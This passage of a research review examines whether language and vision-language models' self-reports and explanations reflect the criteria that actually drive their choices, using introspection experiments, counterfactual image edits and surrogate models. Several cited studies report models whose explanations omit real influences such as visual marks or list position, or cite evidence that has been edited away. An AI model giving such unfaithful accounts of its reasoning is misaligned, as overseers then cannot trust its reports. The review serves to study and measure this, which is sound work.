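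The reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not seen the agents' choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a condo cannot explain the result. Training on examples of correct reports raised the first two correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for weights the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

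Learning to choose by a set of weights does not automatically bring the ability to report them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of different sizes. All of them learned to make the right choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report the new weights. They then followed a 32-billion-parameter model through a longer training run:

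| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the weights it used with the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of the weights it reported with those it used | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model already made good choices at the earlier point, when its reports were nearly useless. Good choices therefore don't guarantee good self-descriptions, so researchers have to check each model's reports separately.

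Atkinson and colleagues also distinguish whether a report is accurate from whether it is grounded, meaning that it arises from the process it describes. Comparing reports with a surrogate tests only accuracy. To look for grounding, they measured which parts of the network mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones.

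Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) are sceptical of stronger claims about introspection. They re-examined experiments in which language models predicted labels derived from their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers did as well using only the input. They accept that Plunkett and colleagues had strong controls against guessing from the input, but note that the models' reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens.

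This distinction could matter for a VLM. A stored belief such as "I give most weight to the number of lives" might be accurate in text mode, but the VLM might repeat it in image mode even if the number no longer affected its answers.

Without special training, models' self-reports vary considerably in accuracy. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had 12 language models choose among five hotels with randomised attributes. The rank correlation between the attributes the models named and those that affected their choices ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. A hotel's position in the list influenced the models' choices, but they didn't mention it, and they cited the brand far more than its tiny effect justified. Freedman and Toni could not have found an unmentioned influence of position, because the models in their study had to pick their reason from the four attributes.

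AlMarri and colleagues had worse results with financial data. They asked four language models whether each feature had a positive, neutral or negative effect, and compared the replies with the features' SHAP values. Average agreement was between 25% and 57%, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. They suspect the models relied on the everyday meanings of feature names, and suggest replacing the names with neutral codes to reduce this.

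### Explanations of images

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) calls a model's explanations faithful if they mention concepts at rates that match the concepts' causal effects on its answers. VLMs often fall short of this standard when the influence comes from the image. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) gave VLMs misleading cues, such as a written hint or a thicker box around one object. Even models trained specifically to reason mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones in their written reasoning.

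In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) combined visual and text cues. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of polygons in 50 scenes that it got right without cues. When marks on the image indicated a wrong colour, the model gave that colour in 44 scenes. When a misleading text hint was added, it did so in 49. Its explanations mentioned only the text hint in 35 of those 49 cases and mentioned the marks in only eight. A reader of the explanations would conclude that the text had misled the model, although the marks alone were usually enough to do so.

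The same experiment shows that a model can mention an influence without resisting it. Adding the text hint reduced the number of wrong answers that mentioned no cue from 40 to 6, but the total number of wrong answers rose.

Editing the image provides a more direct test. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) had VLMs answer a question about a picture and explain the answer. They then used an image editor to change the evidence cited in the explanation, and had the VLM answer and explain again. In one example, a VLM identified a racket and cited its strings as the reason. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the VLM gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

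A response passed if both the answer and the explanation were consistent with the edited picture, so an unchanged answer could still pass. For example, a VLM that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen should still recognise it without headlights, but should stop citing them. The best of six VLMs, Gemini-2.5-flash, scored 0.60 out of 1, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.51. Both models were also in the moral dilemma study.

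Ding and colleagues edited only the features cited in the VLM's explanation, so a VLM could pass their test while relying on a feature the explanation omitted. A surrogate can suggest what that feature might be, and Freedman and Toni's comparison then shows whether it matters more than the cited one.

Having another model judge whether an explanation is convincing would be easier but unreliable. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about images. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers presented without an explanation, but only 29.7% of wrong answers presented with a plausible justification.

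### Running the test on trolley cases

Freedman and Toni's test would need a few changes for a VLM that answers trolley cases in three modes:

1. Ask for "yes" or "no" and for the feature that mattered most, from a fixed list. The list should include "none of these", because a VLM that always acts would otherwise have to name a feature that played no part. Also collect answers without the request for a reason, in case the request changes them.
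2. Fit a surrogate for each mode. For each held-out case, find the feature with the largest SHAP value towards the VLM's answer, after combining the columns for each attribute.
3. Select the cases where this driver differs from the stated reason.
4. Edit the driver, the stated reason and a third feature, one at a time. Also make a new rendering with no edit.
5. Compare how often the answer changes after each edit, separately for each mode.

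The third feature and the unedited rendering provide the baselines that are missing for the 314 cases.

In text mode, an edit might only replace "soldier" with "chef". In image mode, the generator would have to redraw the figure and change the paragraph inside the image while keeping the layout and textures fixed, because presentation can affect a VLM's decisions. Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Persuasion* that edits to features such as background and lighting could substantially change which product, house, job candidate or hotel VLMs chose.

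Caption mode allows two versions of the test. Editing the description and transcript directly shows whether the VLM uses their contents. Editing the image and having the VLM write a new caption also tests whether the change appears in the caption.

In images, swapping an attribute's value is safer than dropping the attribute, because a drawn figure must have a colour even though a written description can omit it. Swapping the value of a two-valued feature reverses its effect instead of removing it, so swaps should change more answers than Freedman and Toni's edits did.

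The six VLMs have already answered a swapped version of every case in the Interaction subset, so Yang and colleagues could look up many of the changed answers and would need new requests mainly for the stated reasons. The stored images also differ in layout and textures, which adds noise in image mode.

If the driver and the stated reason differed in 40% of 410 held-out configurations, there would be about 160 cases per VLM and mode. A gap of 23 percentage points, like the one Freedman and Toni found for "drop", would then have a margin of error of roughly 11 points. That many cases would be enough to detect a gap of this size, but not modest differences between modes.

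An unchanged answer in image mode needs particular care to interpret, because the VLM may not have registered the edit. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter VLM correctly reported a removed part as missing in only 29% of edited images when asked directly, and in 46% with a different prompt. Its internal states distinguished edited from original images much better than its answers did. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in three models. The edited content was often detectable in their middle layers, but their final layers often favoured the answer suggested by the models' prior knowledge.

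Factual questions about the edited feature, like those suggested earlier for checking what a VLM perceives, would help to identify edits that it missed.

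## Can criteria be recovered for ordinary photographs and free text?

A generated trolley case comes with a configuration that supplies the surrogate's input features. Ordinary photographs and prompts don't, so researchers have to choose which features to record and then measure them. They have fitted accurate surrogates this way, but accuracy is weaker evidence that the VLM uses a particular criterion than it is with generated cases, because ordinary features tend to occur together and the chosen list usually leaves out some that matter.

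### Three ways to code features

One option is to measure the input with other software. A segmentation model assigns every pixel of a photograph to a category, and each category's share of the pixels becomes a column. In *Do Street View Imagery and Public Participation GIS align*, Malekzadeh, Willberg and colleagues (2025) described street images of Helsinki with eight columns: vegetation, road, building, road transport, sky, person, sidewalk and terrain. They then used CatBoost to predict how attractive people found each street. A surrogate of a VLM could use the same columns to predict the VLM's ratings instead.

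Pixel shares are easy to compute and repeatable, but they measure the amount of something, not its condition. A mown lawn and an overgrown vacant lot can have the same share of vegetation. The shares also depend on each other, since more sky leaves less room for buildings. The Helsinki researchers therefore dropped any column with a variance inflation factor above 10, meaning the other columns predict more than 90% of its variation. Dropping a column makes the fit more stable, but its effect is then attributed to the remaining columns.

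A language model can supply more meaningful features. *CBVLM* (2025) gives a VLM a short description of a clinical concept and asks whether the concept is present in a medical image. In *From Street Views to Urban Science* (2025), a multimodal model answered questions about street images, and LightGBM used the answers to predict crash rates in Manhattan more accurately than deep learning models did. This shows that such answers can carry a lot of information, but it doesn't reveal a VLM's criteria, because the target was crash rates rather than a VLM's decisions.

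However, the labels may be wrong. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes labels from VLMs as approximations that researchers use in place of the true ones. If the VLM under study also labels the images, it might label a street clean because it rates the street highly overall. The surrogate would then treat the label as a cause of the rating rather than a result of it.

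A plausible list of concepts can also miss most of what a model uses. In *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023) trained linear classifiers to tell malignant from benign growths, using image vectors from CLIP, a model that places images and words in the same space. They then tried to rebuild each classifier's weights from 14 adjectives chosen from lists that ChatGPT had written.

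The results looked sensible. For breast masses, "asymmetric" and "large" pointed towards malignant, and "round" towards benign. But the cosine similarity between the rebuilt weights and the real ones was only 0.11 for breast masses and 0.10 for skin lesions. Squaring these figures shows that the words accounted for about 1% of the weights, though the two sets of weights might still give similar answers more often than this suggests. When 12 people without medical training saw the top words for skin lesions, their accuracy rose from 52% to 62%, so a list of words can help people with a task even if it describes the model poorly.

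The third option is to have people code the features. The AADB photograph dataset includes human scores for 11 aesthetic attributes. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) used these scores to test which attributes could be predicted from the internal states of VLMs, but they could also serve as input features for a surrogate model.

Human coding can capture qualities that segmentation misses, but it takes a lot of work and the results depend on who does it. In the Helsinki study, 24 people gave 24,349 ratings to 1,967 images for a single question about visual appeal. Their personal averages ranged from 3.12 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, so the researchers had to standardise the ratings before combining them. People may also overlook something the VLM responds to. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) notes that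 in ordinary photographs of faces, the labelled attributes are likely to correlate with unlabelled ones such as lighting, pose and expression.

### How a missing feature's credit goes to another

Suppose a VLM labels 1,000 street photographs "yes" or "no" for whether the street is good for walking. The label depends only on whether the street has a sidewalk, and is "yes" for 80% of streets with one and 20% of streets without. The researcher has recorded whether each photograph shows a car, but not whether it shows a sidewalk.

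| | Photographs | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk and car | 450 | 360 |
| Car only | 50 | 10 |
| Sidewalk only | 150 | 120 |
| Neither | 350 | 70 |

Cars have no effect on the VLM's answers. It says "yes" for 80% of photographs with a sidewalk and 20% of those without, whether or not there is a car. But sidewalks are more common in the photographs with cars, so the VLM says "yes" for 370 of the 500 photographs with a car (74%) and 190 of the 500 without one (38%). A tree that has only the car column will split on it, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that cars raise the share of "yes" answers by 36 percentage points.

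Testing the tree on new photographs from the same city would not reveal the mistake. The tree agrees with the VLM 68% of the time, compared with 56% for a surrogate that always outputs "yes", and it would do about as well on the new photographs because cars and sidewalks occur together in those too. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

Something similar may have happened in *City-Wide Perceptions of Neighbourhood Quality using Street View Images* (2022), which trained a random forest on segmentation features to predict how people perceive London streets. Roads and cars predicted walkability, and the paper suggests this may be because sidewalks tend to appear alongside them.

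Examining the tree's errors can help find the missing feature. In the example, the VLM answers "no" for 130 photographs with a car, and the tree gets all of them wrong. Of these, 40 (31%) have no sidewalk, compared with 10% of all photographs with a car, so someone looking through the errors might well notice the pattern. Editing the car out of some photographs and asking the VLM again would be a more direct test.

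### An accurate surrogate with doubtful criteria

Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) faced a similar problem with free text in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*. They trained a language model, DeBERTa, to score school essays on three writing prompts, with about 12,700 essays per prompt. Separate models scored Expression and Conventions (grammar, usage and mechanics). The researchers then described every essay by 61 measured features and trained a random forest to predict each model's scores.

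The forests reached an R² of 0.81 to 0.95 on held-out essays. Linear regressions on six themed averages of the same features reached only 0.33 to 0.57, even though Hemenway and Wolfe tested them on the essays used to fit them. Simplifying the features before fitting the surrogate therefore greatly reduced its fidelity.

But the features meant to represent Conventions had little importance in the forests for Conventions. Among the 15 most important features, those that matched the scoring guide accounted for only 12–18% of the importance, compared with 90–95% for Expression. The top feature in all six forests was "cohesion strength".

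One explanation is that DeBERTa scores Conventions largely by the general quality of an essay. Another is that the grammar features were too crude. The grammar check, for instance, covered only certain subject-verb agreement errors. If DeBERTa's scores reflect errors that the features miss, a forest has to predict those scores from other things careful writers tend to do, such as writing longer and better connected essays. The researchers may also have matched the features to the scoring guide incompletely. Hemenway and Wolfe say that they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

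Feature names can also mislead. "Cohesion strength" combines the overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences, so some of its importance may come from essay length. "Average word frequency" is calculated from word length. Adding grammatical errors to some essays, while keeping their length and content the same, would directly test whether the Conventions score depends on grammar.

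### Rules for a judge of harmful text

All of these methods need a list of features before fitting starts. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) instead extract the features from the texts as they go. They studied language models used as judges to classify texts as harmful or harmless.

Their first algorithm, CLoVE, explains single verdicts. In one example, a judge wrongly labelled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. CLoVE works in three steps:

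1. A separate language model argues for each possible verdict and condenses the arguments into short concepts, such as "culinary context".
2. LIME identifies the words that pushed the judge towards each verdict. Here, "cut off" pushed towards harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" towards harmless.
3. Another language model removes any concept that these words do not support.

The remaining concepts form a rule: harmful *because* of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, *despite* the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

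The second algorithm, GloVE, combines many such rules into a global surrogate. It puts all the concepts into a network and connects those that came from the same rule. It then finds a cluster of similar concepts, and a language model suggests labels for the cluster. A program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept implies each label. GloVE keeps the label that the most concepts imply and merges those concepts into it. After several rounds of merging, it derives rules from the remaining connections. A rule predicts "harmful" if a text contains a specific supporting concept and at least one of the opposing concepts connected to it.

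Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that finds influential words and fits a decision tree to them. The table shows how often each surrogate agreed with two judges on seven datasets:

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
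| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

GloVE was clearly better for Granite Guardian, with higher agreement on six datasets and a tie on BeaverTails. For LlamaGuard, its agreement was higher only on SafeRLHF and lower on five datasets. Most of these five gaps were small, but the one on OpenAIMod was 11 percentage points.

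On some datasets, GELPE did worse than its agreement rate suggests. Gajcin and colleagues also report F1, which is low when a surrogate misses most of the harmful verdicts. On BeaverTails, both surrogates agreed with LlamaGuard 73% of the time, but GloVE had an F1 of 0.70 and GELPE only 0.16. If F1 was calculated for harmful verdicts, as is usual, GELPE correctly predicted "harmful" for about 3% of all the texts and GloVE for about 32%.

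The highest scores may only reflect that the model gave the same answer most of the time. If LlamaGuard labelled 93% of AgentHarm harmful, a surrogate that always output "harmful" would match GloVE's 93% agreement and F1 of 0.96. Small differences between the methods may also be due to chance, because GloVE's agreement with Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod was 83% in the main comparison but 74% in a separate experiment.

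The strength of CLoVE's check is also unclear. Gajcin and colleagues say it verifies that the concepts are sufficient to flip the judge's verdict, but the check they describe only tests whether a concept fits words that LIME found influential. If the word "cut" influenced a judge on its own, the concept "distressing imagery" would still pass. Rewriting the question to remove the imagery but keep the word would show which of them influences the judge.

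In a study with 18 participants, nine saw GloVE's rules and nine saw GELPE's, and each person predicted a judge's verdicts on ten prompts. The GloVE group was correct 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, a difference of about two answers out of 90 that was not statistically significant. There was no group without an explanation, so it is possible that neither set of rules helped. Participants did rate GloVE's rules as more useful. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that people struggled to understand the rules, and they plan to simplify them.

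### A tree that nobody fitted to the answers

*Language Model as Visual Explainer* (Yang and Wang, 2024) also uses a language model to name the features, but for image classifiers that learned only from pixels. Its method, LVX, produces a tree of attributes for each category. For dogs, the tree might include a wet nose and floppy ears.

A language model writes the first version of the tree. For each attribute, LVX then collects 5 to 30 example images from a search engine or an image generator and passes them through the classifier, which turns each one into a vector. It assigns every training image of a dog to the attribute with the closest example. It then prunes the attributes with the fewest images and prompts the language model for more detail on those with the most. Yang and Wang repeated this process five times.

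When the classifier labels a new image "dog", LVX finds the closest attributes in the dog tree and presents the paths to them as the explanation.

LVX produces a tree that looks like a decision tree, with the classifier's answer at the root. Because the tree starts from that answer, it makes no predictions to check and is not a surrogate.

The attributes might also have no effect on the answer. The classifiers first turn an image into a vector and then turn the vector into a category, and LVX compares only the vectors. If the second step didn't use any information about noses, an image could still be close to the examples of wet noses, and LVX would then list a wet nose among the reasons for "dog". The tree can show which attributes the classifier can distinguish, but an attribute is a decision criterion only if it also affects the answer.

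### VLM judgments of real photographs

*ConceptSMILE* (2026) fits trees to a VLM's output on real images. It makes many altered versions of a retinal photograph, records how the VLM's confidence in clinical concepts changes, and trains an XGBoost surrogate on the results. Fidelity was moderate for the VLM and varied more than for MedSAM, a medical segmentation model tested the same way. The paper suggests that MedSAM was easier to imitate because structures such as blood vessels have a definite place in the image. These surrogates are local, so they do not show the VLM's criteria in general.

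A simple global surrogate can be worked out from the results of Malekzadeh, Biernacka and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Greenspace Attractiveness with ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini*. They had VLMs judge greenspaces in the Polish city of Łódź from street photographs, and compared the verdicts with those of residents. They also sorted the sites into formal greenspaces, such as parks, and informal ones, such as wasteland. These are the results for GPT-4o when it answered as a generic citizen:

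| | Sites | GPT-4o said "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 254 | 224 (88%) |
| Informal | 108 | 19 (18%) |

A decision tree with one split, which predicts "attractive" for formal sites and "unattractive" for informal ones, agrees with GPT-4o on 313 of the 362 sites (86%, kappa 0.69). Residents agreed with GPT-4o on only 73%, so the type of site predicts GPT-4o's verdict better than residents' opinions do.

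Even so, the tree doesn't reveal GPT-4o's criterion. A site's official status is seldom visible in a photograph, so "formal" probably stands for visible features such as mown grass, paths or benches. The way the researchers collected the images may also have contributed. For large parks, they chose up to ten images by hand to show a range of features, including playgrounds and seating. Street photographs of informal sites often gave a poor view of the greenspace.

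The researchers measured ten kinds of visual content in the photographs, including greenery, buildings and street furniture, but compared these measurements with the reasons the VLMs gave, not with their verdicts. A surrogate that included the ten measurements as well as the type of site could show whether any of the ten explains the effect of formality.

Data for training a larger surrogate already exist for Helsinki. In *Urban Visual Appeal According to ChatGPT*, Malekzadeh, Willberg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rate the visual appeal of more than 1,800 street images. Compared with human raters, GPT-4 favoured green suburbs and gave lower scores to the dense city centre. The Helsinki model with eight segmentation columns was trained on human ratings of images collected in the same way. Training a second model on GPT-4's ratings would produce a surrogate of GPT-4, and comparing the two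 models would show whether greenery influences GPT-4's ratings more than people's.

### Did the image or the text decide?

Many photographs reach a VLM together with text, so a surrogate that codes only the image can miss a major influence on the VLM's decision. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, found that VLMs' decisions about chest X-rays depended mainly on the accompanying text, even when the image contained the evidence. Irrelevant clinical history also strongly influenced the decisions.

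*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced counterfactual modality attribution, which estimates how much the image and the text each contributed to one answer. The method first searches for small edits to the image and text that together change the answer. Generative models generate candidate edits, and the vision-language model's answer probabilities guide the search. The method then compares four inputs: the original pair, the original image with the edited text, the edited image with the original text, and the edited pair.

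Let *v* be the log-odds of the original answer against all the others, with the name in brackets showing which parts are original. The contributions are

Φ(image) = *v*(image) − *v*(neither),

Φ(text) = *v*(text) − *v*(neither),

Φ(joint) = *v*(both) − *v*(image) − *v*(text) + *v*(neither).

Suppose a VLM answers "pneumonia" for an X-ray and a short report. The log-odds of that answer are 2.0 for the original pair, 1.0 when only the text is edited, −1.0 when only the image is edited and −1.5 when both are edited. Starting from the edited pair, restoring the image adds 2.5 and restoring the text adds 0.5. Restoring both adds 3.5, so the remaining 0.5 comes from the combination. The image accounts for 71% of the total, so it influenced the answer most.

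Hasić and colleagues tested the method on classifiers they had trained to rely on either the image or the text. It identified the correct one for all 100 inputs to each classifier. They also trained a classifier to label medical images as abnormal whenever a certain hospital marker appeared. The image's average share rose from 19% without the marker to 78% with it. InterSHAP, an older method, identified whether the image or the text dominated just as well and detected such shortcuts almost as well. The new method's main advantage is that its edits also show where the shortcut is. On the medical images, the edited region overlapped closely with the marker.

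The method was then applied to a commercial VLM, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 dermatology cases with five possible answers each. The text's average share was 30% for the cases with the shortest descriptions and 53% for those with the longest, while the image's share fell from 42% to 16%. The pattern is plausible, but the true shares are unknown, so it doesn't confirm that the method is accurate for commercial VLMs. The results also depend on which edits the search happens to find.

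The method needs answer probabilities and takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one GPU, so processing 10,240 inputs, the size of the Interaction subset, would take about 5 to 8.5 days. It would be more practical to run it on a few hundred inputs before building a surrogate, to find out whether the feature list should focus on the image, the text or both.
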